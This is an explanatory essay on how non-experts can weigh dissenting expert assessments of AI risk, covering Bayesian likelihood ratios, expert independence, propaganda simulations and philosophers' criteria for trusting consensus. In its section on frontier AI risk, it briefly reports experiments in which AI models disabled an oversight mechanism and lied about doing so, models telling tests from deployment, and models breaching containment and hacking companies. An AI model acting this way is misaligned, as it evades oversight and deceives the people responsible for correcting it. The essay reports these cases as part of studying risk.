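# What makes a dissenting expert assessment of AI risk credible as evidence

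## What is a dissenting expert assessment?

A dissenting expert assessment is a report, or a sustained argument, in which qualified people reject a main conclusion that most specialists on the question accept. Governments, companies and independent critics have produced such assessments about climate change, nuclear radiation and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

People who use these documents can rarely test their conclusions. A legislator may read a report with well-qualified authors, a long list of references, and a conclusion opposite to that of most other experts. She cannot rerun a climate model or train an AI system to see who is right, but she can find out who wrote, commissioned, funded and reviewed the report, and must then decide how much weight to give those facts.

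### Four forms of dissent

A minority statement is a dissent that members of an expert body publish within that body's own report. *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), a report by a US advisory committee, includes statements by Edward Radford and Harald Rossi, two members who declined to endorse it. The committee's estimate of the harm from low doses depended on which curve its members used to extrapolate from higher doses. Many of them favoured a linear-quadratic curve, on which the risk from a dose D is aD + bD². Radford argued for a linear curve (aD alone) and Rossi for a pure quadratic one (bD² alone). When fitted to the same high-dose data, Radford's curve gives a higher risk at low doses than the committee's preferred curve, and Rossi's gives a lower one.

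A parallel report covers the same topics as an established assessment but comes from outside the body that produced it. Its authors need not disagree with the established assessment. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), for instance, overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues and shares much of its outlook. A parallel report becomes a dissent when its authors reject the established assessment's conclusions.

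In a commissioned report, a sponsor sets the question, chooses the authors or controls publication. Some sponsors want a report that challenges the consensus. The US Department of Energy's 2025 report on greenhouse gases, written by five scientists the department recruited, is a recent example.

Some dissenting assessments are critiques that no client commissioned. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. In *Science and speculation*, an essay on whether people will agree about AI risks in time, Cotra (2026) strongly disagreed with them about the danger but had more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her worries do. Narayanan and Kapoor are also listed as contributors to the International AI Safety Report. Because people can dissent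 from one claim and help write the mainstream account of the rest, it is safer to describe a conclusion as dissenting than a person.

A reader can tell from the form of an assessment what to check first. With a commissioned report, the obvious worry is that the sponsor influenced it. A newsletter essay doesn't raise that worry, but possibly no outside specialist read it before it was published.

### Agreement, testimony and argument

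A consensus is agreement on a claim among the large majority of specialists who study it. People often take consensus as a sign of what is known and expert disagreement as a sign of what is uncertain. IAI TV's *scientific consensus needs dissent* starts from this habit.

It can be hard to tell exactly what the specialists agreed on, however. The members of the UN panel described their report as a "broad consensus" and added that no member need endorse every point in it. The 1980 radiation committee agreed that its report treated each interpretation fairly, but not on which curve was right. A report can even contain a claim that none of its authors believed when they wrote it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an example involving the UN Population Commission. Different members work out the population trends in North, Central and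 South America without sharing their results, so the combined statement about all three regions is new to all of them when the report appears. Anyone who cites a consensus against a dissenter should therefore check which statement the majority accepted.

Expert agreement is also distinct from the evidence behind it, and the two can arise at different times. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, which by Cotra's reckoning was about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus and ninety-four years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She explains the lag by comparing science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence because it does not meet the rules. Strict rules make science slow, but they also allow people who began with very different assumptions to agree, because the evidence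 that survives is strong enough to overwhelm those differences. Agreement may also come before the evidence, when specialists adopt one another's conclusions without examining the grounds.

A reader who accepts a dissenting assessment without being able to examine its grounds is relying on testimony, which means believing a claim because somebody says so. Philosophers disagree about when this is reasonable. Reductionists hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that the listener has a presumptive right to believe what she is told unless she has good reason to think it false. The two schools nearly agree about dissenting assessments, because the contrary word of most other specialists is a good reason to think the dissenters wrong. On either view, the reader therefore needs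 positive grounds for trusting the dissenters.

In a related dispute, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's testimony should replace the listener's own reasons on a question. Jennifer Lackey and others object that this would require people to believe an otherwise reliable authority who told them something monstrous. They treat expert testimony as a very strong reason to be added to the listener's other reasons. Zagzebski's rule gives little help when two sets of authorities contradict each other, since the reader would first have to decide which set's testimony should replace their own reasons.

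Accepting a claim on argument means believing it because one has followed the reasoning and found that it holds. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) described how argument and authority combine. If a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old each make a surprising assertion about rocks, a listener sensibly believes the geologist. If both then present full and equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at best a minor advantage. Yudkowsky explained this with a causal chain in which the truth of a claim gives rise to evidence and arguments, and experts form their beliefs from these. An expert's belief is therefore a clue to arguments the listener has not seen, and it adds little once she has seen them.

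He illustrated the point with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and, when running, leaves the pavement slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning the hour changes nothing. In the same way, for a listener who has the whole argument,

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

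Who sponsors an expert matters far more when the expert offers testimony than when they offer an argument. If an oil company or an AI developer picks five scientists because it knows their opinions, their agreement is very weak evidence that the company is right. But a correct calculation is still correct if the company paid for it.

Yudkowsky's equation holds only under conditions that readers of long technical reports seldom meet. The reader has to understand the argument; otherwise the technical terms are "just impressive noises". Some steps require judgment that takes decades to acquire. And a better-informed expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. So a report's sponsor is still partly relevant to its credibility, because a lay reader can check every reference and still not know which studies the report omits.

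### What the three tests are meant to detect

In practice, a reader follows some of the expert's reasoning and takes the rest on trust. She can test the part she takes on trust by checking for independence, disclosure of interests and peer review.

Experts can be independent of a sponsor and of one another. They are independent of a sponsor when the sponsor cannot determine their conclusion through selection, payment, instructions or control of publication. This test is meant to catch a report that would have reached the same conclusion whatever the evidence, or that nobody would have published had it reached a different one. Experts are independent of one another when their errors do not share a cause, such as the same data, training or funder, or a habit of deferring to the same senior figure. If five people all rely on one flawed dataset, counting their signatures separately is double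 counting, because together they amount to little more than one opinion. This applies to the majority as much as to the dissenters.

Disclosure tells readers about an expert's conflicts of interest, which are financial, professional or personal stakes that could bias the expert's judgment. Speaking about public warnings of AI catastrophe at a UN event in September 2026, Joelle Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, identified her both as a member of the UN's scientific panel and as an executive at Google DeepMind, which develops frontier systems. Knowing both roles lets readers take her employment into account, but it doesn't establish whether her employment has influenced her opinion.

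In peer review, qualified people who did not write a work examine it before or after publication. The review is meant to catch mistakes, omitted studies and unsupported steps that a lay reader would miss. Of the three tests, it comes closest to checking the argument itself. The lay reader still relies on testimony, however, because she has to trust that the reviewers were competent and diligent.

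A reader can apply all of these without judging anyone's character. Cotra thinks scientific institutions are designed to work this way because everyone has biases and conflicts of interest, and outsiders can check whether authors followed a rule such as peer review much more easily than whether they are virtuous.

### Frontier AI risk, and dissent in both directions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Experts associate it with four broad groups of dangers. Misuse is the deliberate use of these systems for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Accidents are unintended failures, such as fabricated information or faulty code, and they matter more in more critical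 settings. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute fears catastrophic failures if operators use AI models to run nuclear systems, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, which quotes her from a WIRED panel of experts. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require systems with the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Social harm includes lost jobs, weakened critical thinking and the concentration of power in a few firms and countries.

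Direct evidence is plentiful for some AI risks and scarce for the most severe. Fraud and cyberattacks leave victims and records, but nobody has yet observed a permanent loss of human control, so researchers study that risk through models, theory and laboratory experiments. In one experiment, AI models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. It is unclear how far such behaviour carries over to stronger systems in real use, and testing has become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), by the Washington State public-affairs broadcaster TVW, mentions more recent reports of frontier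 models that breached containment during testing and hacked into real companies. Those incidents are evidence about the early steps towards loss of control, but they do not show whether people could recover from a larger incident. The UN panel and Bengio and colleagues both say that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because waiting for conclusive proof may mean acting too late, while acting early may entrench measures that do not work.

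With so little direct evidence, experts depart from the mainstream in both directions. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, and note that some experts find it implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. An expert who is confident either way therefore dissents from that position. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and sees centralized control of AI as the biggest danger. Khlaaf complains that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and put the probability that the world ends in 2030 at zero, according to *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the September dispute.

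Other experts think the mainstream view understates the risk. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that superintelligent AI built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". He put the median view among surveyed AI researchers at about a 10% chance of human extinction, so by his own account he is more pessimistic than most of the field. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in July 2026 said it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication by AI.

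Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. By Chen's account, he distinguished at about the same time between what scientists know about the risks of AI and what they can reasonably infer from that knowledge, and said that experts still differ over the inferences. Other researchers can test a dissenter's challenge to a laboratory result by repeating the experiment, but they can check much less when the dissenter accepts the result and disputes what it implies about systems that do not yet exist.

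## How far should a dissenting report change a reader's mind?

A reader who cannot check what a dissenter claims about future systems can still ask how much the claim should move her. Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates a belief before some evidence to the belief after it, gives an exact answer if she can put rough numbers on two probabilities. In its odds form the rule is

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

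The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A report that was equally likely to appear either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, even if it looks impressive.

### A worked example

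Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that some risk is low and a 60% chance that it is high. Her odds on "low" are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real panels.

A reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the risk is low. She then reads a report from an open panel, whose organisers chose the members for their qualifications, without regard to their views on this question. Such a panel makes mistakes, but its conclusion depends on the evidence. Suppose it would report "low" with probability 0.7 if the risk is low and 0.2 if the risk is high. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, so a "low" report raises her odds that the risk is low from 2/3 to 7/3, which is a probability of 70%.

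Suppose a sponsor picked the panel's members for their known views, so that the panel would report "low" with probability 0.95 if the risk is low and 0.90 if it is high. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so a "low" report raises the reader's belief that the risk is low from 40% to about 41%.

| Panel | Chance of a "low" report if the risk is low | Chance of a "low" report if the risk is high | Belief in low risk after a "low" report | Belief in low risk after a "high" report |
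|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.70 | 0.20 | 70% | 20% |
| Hand-picked | 0.95 | 0.90 | 41% | 25% |

The hand-picked panel's report lost its evidential weight when the sponsor chose the members, because that choice made the conclusion nearly certain whether or not it was true. This holds even if the members believe everything they write and know as much as anyone on the open panel.

The last column of the table covers statements against interest, in which people reach a conclusion that they or their sponsor would rather avoid. The hand-picked panel would report "high" with probability 0.10 if the risk is high and 0.05 if it is low. Because a "high" report is twice as likely when the risk is high, it raises the reader's belief in a high risk from 60% to 75%. That is a much bigger change than the same panel can cause by reporting "low", but smaller than the change from an open panel's "high"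 report, which would take her to 80%.

So a statement against interest is strong evidence only if people in that position would rarely make it when it was false. They might make a false one because they had fallen out with the sponsor or wanted to look independent. If the hand-picked panel would wrongly report "high" only 1% of the time, the ratio would be 10 and her belief in a high risk would reach 94%. It can also be hard to tell whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest. An AI developer that warns about its own products might lose customers, or it might persuade investors that the products are powerful.

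Sponsors can get a similar effect by choosing among reports instead of authors. Suppose a sponsor secretly commissions five open panels, whose errors are independent, and publishes one "low" report if any panel produces one. At least one panel will almost certainly report "low" if the risk is low, but the chance is still about 67% if the risk is high. The published report looks exactly like one from a single open panel, but its likelihood ratio is about 1.5 rather than 3.5, so the reader's belief that the risk is low should rise only to about 50%.

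These ratios apply only to what the reader takes on trust, not to any argument in the report that she can check for herself.

### Why counting authors misleads

Suppose that five open panels all report "low" and that their errors are independent. The reader can then multiply their five ratios of 3.5 to get about 525, which would take her from 40% to 99.7%. If all five relied on the same faulty dataset, however, they count as about one report, and she should stop at around 70%.

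Most groups of experts fall somewhere in between. For numerical estimates, statisticians have a formula for how many independent experts a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula assumes that the experts' errors are typically the same size, that every pair's errors are equally correlated, and that the reader takes a plain average of the estimates.

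Forty experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two experts whose errors are unrelated (40 / 20.5 ≈ 1.95). Five experts with the same correlation already count as 1.67, so the other thirty-five signatures add less than a third of an expert. With a correlation of r, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is two here, however many people sign. Four experts with unrelated errors would provide about twice as much evidence as the forty.

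The formula only approximates real groups, because experts come in clusters and yes-or-no verdicts don't follow it exactly. Nobody can calculate r for forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown, so the formula is best used as a warning about how quickly additional experts stop mattering.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, made the same point about beliefs. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers agree with the guru, but a listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. To see why, suppose that expert X believes a claim, and the reader then learns that expert Y believes it too. She should multiply the likelihood ratio from X's belief by

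P(Y agrees with X | the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X | the claim is false).

A blind follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the factor is 1. It is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same in both cases. Y's agreement is evidence for X's view only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

Goldman described two ways in which a second expert's agreement with a first can add evidence. The second may reach the belief without relying on the first, for example by running a separate experiment. Or the second may start from the first expert's reasons, consider objections the first overlooked, and find that they fail. Either way, the second expert might have caught a mistake. A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on each other. Goldman doubted that readers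 can assume independence, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties.

Other philosophers think Goldman went too far. In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady agreed that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he argued that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey objected that people can depend on a source and still use their own judgment. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her objection with a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. If the student double-checked the answer first, his agreement is worth something. If he only satisfied himself that the classmate was good at logic, his copying is still evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, his opinion is worthless because he formed it irrationally,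 and Lackey saw no need for a special principle about dependence to explain that.

Barnett replied with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads. Millions of other people judge it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Barnett thinks an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions all use the same method. On his account, an opinion adds no evidence when someone who knew the other opinions could have predicted it with certainty.

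Goldman's factor can accommodate Lackey's careful student, who is somewhat more likely to copy a classmate when the classmate is right. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what should count as dependence, and it makes little difference to a reader's calculation. Barnett's account also fits the hand-picked panel, whose conclusion a reader could have predicted from its membership. When looking at a list of signatories, it is useful to find out what each person did before signing. An expert who went through the underlying studies adds some evidence even if she began from a colleague's draft.

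### How genuine studies can mislead

A sponsor can also leave researchers alone and choose which of their findings policymakers hear about. The tobacco industry did this in the 1950s, while also funding its own research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer simulation to test whether the tactic could work on policymakers who update by Bayes' rule on everything they receive.

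The scientists in the simulation compare two actions, A and B, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either a little better than A or a little worse. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence in B. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, and the scientists share results with their neighbours in a network and update their beliefs. The policymakers run no trials. They start out sceptical of B, and each listens to a certain number of scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows the policymakers only those that make B look worse than A.

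The propagandist passes on only real studies. If B works 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies will show B succeeding fewer than five times by chance. With twenty scientists testing B, that gives him about five misleading studies to choose from per round.

Under many settings of Weatherall and colleagues' model, the scientists converged on the truth while a propagandist left the policymakers almost certain of the falsehood. Without the propagandist, the policymakers lagged a little behind the scientists but ended up with accurate beliefs. On average, the results that scientists share raise the policymakers' confidence in the truth, and those the propagandist shares lower it. When the propagandist's effect is stronger, a long scientific debate helps him, because he has more time to collect and share results that happen to point the wrong way.

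Larger studies help the policymakers a great deal. With a thousand trials per study, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way. It also helps if each policymaker listens to more scientists. But adding scientists to the field often made things worse when policymakers kept listening to the same number, because the propagandist then had more studies to use.

In another version, the propagandist runs his own trials honestly but publishes only the results he likes. His best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. If he splits a thousand trials into a thousand one-trial studies, he can expect to publish about 450 failures of B and withhold the successes. Weatherall and colleagues concluded that sharing other people's work is often more effective than this, as well as cheaper and harder to detect.

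They also discussed funding scientists whose methods or topics already suit the sponsor, a tactic closer to selecting authors. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer, because another cause of the disease drew attention away from smoking.

People who don't intend to mislead can have a similar effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who, to be fair, reported one result on each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. They never did better than when the journalist picked two results at random. A legislature takes a similar risk when it invites one witness from each side of a lopsided question.

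The simulated policymakers are more naive than real ones need be, because they treat the propagandist's studies as a random sample, which is like using a ratio of 3.5 for the hand-picked panel. Weatherall and colleagues suggested that policymakers might protect themselves by allowing for the filtering, but left that for future work. Some policymakers also received the same study twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the general pattern remained. A simulation can only show that the tactic could work, so Weatherall and colleagues also relied on the historical record for their claim that it did work for tobacco.

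A reader who has checked a dissenting report's references still needs to know how many studies the report left out and whether those studies support the opposite conclusion.

### When agreement is too uniform

Selection tends to make evidence more uniform than honest error would, so uniformity can be a warning sign. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out how strong a warning it is.

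One of their examples is a police identity parade. They assumed, from earlier experiments, that a witness picks out the culprit about 52% of the time if he is there, and estimated that a witness picks an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that in a biased parade each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt rises with each of the first three witnesses who all pick the suspect, falls with each further one who agrees, and never reaches 95%.

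This is because fair parades with witnesses this fallible rarely produce long unanimous runs. Even if the suspect is guilty, the chance that all ten witnesses will pick him in a fair parade is little more than one in a thousand. By the tenth identification, a biased parade is the more likely explanation. Gunn and colleagues saw the same reasoning in a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him.

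The effect is also large in the panel example. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the open panels share a flaw that makes them report "low" regardless of the truth. Four unanimous panels would then raise the reader's belief from 40% to about 93%, but ten would raise it only to about 72%, barely higher than one panel would.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. In Gunn and colleagues' main model, the bias is either absent or severe, and it affects every witness alike. The effect also requires witnesses unreliable enough that complete agreement would be surprising. If each witness were right 99.9% of the time, nobody should be suspicious when ten of them agree.

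Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, applied similar reasoning to scientists, who can be wrong individually and also feel pressure to conform. He considered a layperson who knows that most experts accept a theory. If the rest accept it too, they may have judged the evidence for themselves, or they may have adopted the majority's opinion uncritically, which he calls groupthink. Groupthink would probably produce complete unanimity, so a few holdouts suggest that the experts were making up their own minds.

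In his numerical example, the layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept the theory. She gives groupthink a probability of 1%. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Support for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it and 5 do not. Acceptance by all 100 still supports the theory, but only about as much as acceptance by 86.

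Dellsén did not claim that this always holds. It depends on how likely the layperson thinks each pattern of opinion would be with and without groupthink. It also applies only where experts might reasonably be mistaken, so unanimity about the shape of the Earth is not suspicious. Where the argument applies, it supports the majority. Among climate papers that took a position on human-caused warming, roughly 3% did not endorse it. By Dellsén's reasoning, that dissent may make the theory more credible to a layperson than complete agreement would.

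A dissenting report can strengthen the view it attacks by showing that specialists in the field feel free to disagree. But it is much weaker evidence of how the other specialists formed their opinions if a sponsor sought out the dissenters than if the dissent arose within the field unprompted.

Disagreement about neighbouring questions can help in a similar way. In an earlier paper, *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén argued that experts who disagree about much else in their field probably do not agree too easily, which is a reason to think that their shared conclusions are justified. The argument works only if experts are more likely to disagree in this way when their consensus is justified than when it is not. He gave the example of geneticists whom the US National Academy of Sciences asked to report on atomic radiation in the 1950s. They published their agreed conclusions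 in 1956 but left out much of their disagreement on related issues, apparently because they feared that it would undermine their authority. If Dellsén is right, publishing that disagreement could have given readers more reason to trust them. The radiation committee of 1980 printed its members' dissents, so readers could see how freely the members had disagreed.

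## How can a non-expert judge between disagreeing experts?

Readers of the 1980 radiation report could see that Edward Radford and Harald Rossi disagreed with most of the committee and with each other, but few could work out who was right. Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem. A novice, in his sense, has no opinion on the disputed subject, or has one she doesn't trust enough to use. She has to choose between two people who both claim to know the answer but contradict each other, and she doesn't have time to become an expert herself.

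Goldman compared the non-expert to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is. Goldman looked for similar checks on intellectual experts and examined five kinds of evidence.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

A novice can start with the experts' arguments. Most premises in a technical argument are what Goldman called esoteric, meaning only specialists can tell whether they are true. The novice will also struggle to judge whether the premises support the conclusion. Still, if one expert rebuts all of the other's evidence and the other never rebuts anything, she has some reason to think the first knows more. But a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than he is. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman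 cited, warned that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one, as they do in adversarial courts.

Agreement from other experts, the second source, helps only as far as their errors are independent, which an outsider can rarely establish. Goldman treated credentials as a further form of agreement. Examiners award a doctorate when they are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows what they take to be the basic facts. If the examiners are wrong about those facts, an outsider can't tell from the doctorate, and in many public disputes both experts have one.

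Interests and biases are easier for a novice to discover. If one expert has a reason to distort the truth and the other has none, she should trust the second more. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This evidence is less useful when both experts have an interest. It fails altogether when a whole field shares a bias, for example because its members habitually overstate their findings to attract funding. Asking other people in the field doesn't help an outsider then, because they share the bias.

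Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence. He argued that novices who can't judge an expert's claims today can still check some of them later, because a claim that only experts can assess now may later become easy for anyone to verify. Only an astronomer can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone who is there on the day will be able to see it. An expert who repeatedly gets such questions right must have some knowledge that other people lack. Novices can then extend some trust to people whom that expert has trained or vouches for. But a juror has no time to investigate records, and a forecast about an unprecedented catastrophe can't become part of anyone's record until the forecast period ends.

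Goldman called his conclusion mixed. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and casts doubt on whether novices can reliably settle these conflicts by assessing either the issue or the experts.

### Anderson's criteria for lay people

The philosopher Anderson (2011) was more hopeful, arguing in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to trust on a scientific question. She gave criteria for assessing expertise, honesty, epistemic responsibility and consensus.

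Anderson ranked expertise in eight levels. The lowest four, in ascending order, are lay people, people with a science degree, scientists with doctorates in other fields, and statisticians judging another field's use of statistics. Above them are people with doctorates in the field itself, then those who regularly publish research in it, then those whose findings other experts build on, and finally the field's leaders. Anderson thought that trust should rise most steeply over the top three levels.

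Anderson's warning signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. She uses "epistemic responsibility" to mean that experts answer to others who study the question. They evade this duty if they refuse to share data without good reason or take their ideas to the press before making their case to specialists. She also counts it against people if they promote well-known crackpot theories on other subjects.

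Her most original test is for dialogic irrationality, her term for repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. Suppose a critic of evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists six fossil animals that show the gradual change from a four-legged land mammal to the modern whale, and the critic simply repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the critic has not answered the palaeontologist.

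Finally, a lay person should check reviews of the research literature, surveys of experts and statements by leading scientific bodies to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson advised lay people to suspend judgment until a consensus forms and then accept it, even if a handful of scientists still object.

To show that this is practical, she applied it to climate change using only the results of a simple Google search in April 2010, mostly Wikipedia and the pages it linked to. In one survey of research papers, 75% endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In another survey, 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. The Oregon Petition, on the other side, had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed a degree in atmospheric,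 environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those who claimed a doctorate in climate science and found one active researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign.

Anderson answered the objection that journals were refusing to publish sound dissenting papers by arguing that the dissenters would then have made the rejected papers public, along with the referees' comments, and they had not. Michael Fuerstein objected that climate change is an unusually clear case, and that a similar search on supply-side economics turns up a lot of terminology but no clear report of a consensus. Anderson replied that knowledgeable people ought to provide readable sources on such questions. That concedes a good deal, because her method works only where somebody has already summarised expert opinion honestly. Her criteria still appear in professional guidance for journalists,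 such as a Reuters Institute paper (2026) that includes them alongside its own rules of thumb.

### A dissenter with real credentials

Most of the climate dissenters Anderson discussed had published little or nothing in the field. Radford and Rossi are harder to judge. Both had the standing to sit on the radiation committee and published their reasons alongside the majority's, where other specialists could answer them. Neither's conduct as a dissenter would have failed Anderson's criteria, yet they disagreed with the committee in opposite directions, so they could not both be right.

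An articulate, well-informed dissenter can also nearly always pass the test for dialogic irrationality, because a false answer can still have the form of a rational one. Anderson imagined the critic of evolution replying instead that two of the fossil animals were reptiles. That claim is false, but she accepted that a lay listener could not then fault him for failing to respond.

Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked the "hockey stick", a graph that shows a steep rise in northern temperatures in the twentieth century. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) recounts the dispute. McIntyre and McKitrick's first paper, in 2003, claimed that the graph rested on bad data, but they had used an incorrect version of the dataset. In 2005 they argued that the hockey stick appeared only because of how the tree-ring data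 had been centred for principal component analysis, a method that reduces a large dataset to a few main patterns. Other researchers found that the pair's rule for deciding which patterns to keep had excluded the one that represented global warming. A non-expert could easily see that the two lacked credentials, but would have needed to understand the method to find that mistake.

People also apply these criteria unevenly. Anderson described an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author said global warming posed a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same author said the risk was low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second considered him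 one.

Anderson's criteria are therefore more useful for identifying bad sources than for choosing between good ones. When a dissenter meets the criteria, the reader has to follow Anderson's advice and accept the consensus, if there is one. The reader then needs a way to tell whether the specialists agree for good reasons.

### When a consensus deserves trust

The philosopher Helen Longino, in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), set out four conditions under which criticism makes a scientific community more reliable:

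- The community has public venues, such as journals and conferences, where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Its members take up the criticism, so that their beliefs change over time in response to it.
- Critics and defenders appeal to shared standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- Members have a tempered equality of intellectual authority. Some know more than others, but nobody's view prevails because of political or economic power.

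These conditions apply equally to the majority and the dissenters. A critic who ignores every answer violates the second condition, and so does a field that lets critics speak but never changes anything in response. An outsider can check whether venues for criticism exist, and can sometimes find a case in which a critic changed the prevailing view in the field. It is harder to tell whether a field has ignored a criticism because it was unwelcome or because it was bad.

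Miller's related account, *When is consensus knowledge based?*, treats consensus as a fact that needs explaining. If a kitchen has a mousehole, chewed cheese and the sound of squeaking, the best explanation is a mouse. Likewise, a reader may infer that specialists know something if their knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement.

A non-expert has to rule out three rival explanations for experts' agreement. The experts might be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. They might share a bias or have misleading evidence. Or they might have agreed for reasons unconnected with the evidence. Miller's example of the third is the 1956 radiation report by geneticists, who hid their disagreements partly to stop physicists from claiming authority over radiation safety and partly because they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

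Miller argued that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions hold. The specialists must use the same standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they agree about the same thing. Several different lines of evidence must appear to support the conclusion, which makes luck less likely. And the group must be socially diverse, because people with different backgrounds and interests are less likely to share a bias or motive. Each condition is a matter of degree, and a few dissenters don't destroy a consensus. Miller counted the view that HIV causes AIDS as a consensus, although a few scientists reject it.

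A reader can judge fairly well how diverse the specialists are by looking at who they work for, where they live and who funds them. She will usually need help to tell whether two lines of evidence are separate.

### How much evidence is enough?

Experts sometimes disagree because they have different views about what would happen if they were wrong. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

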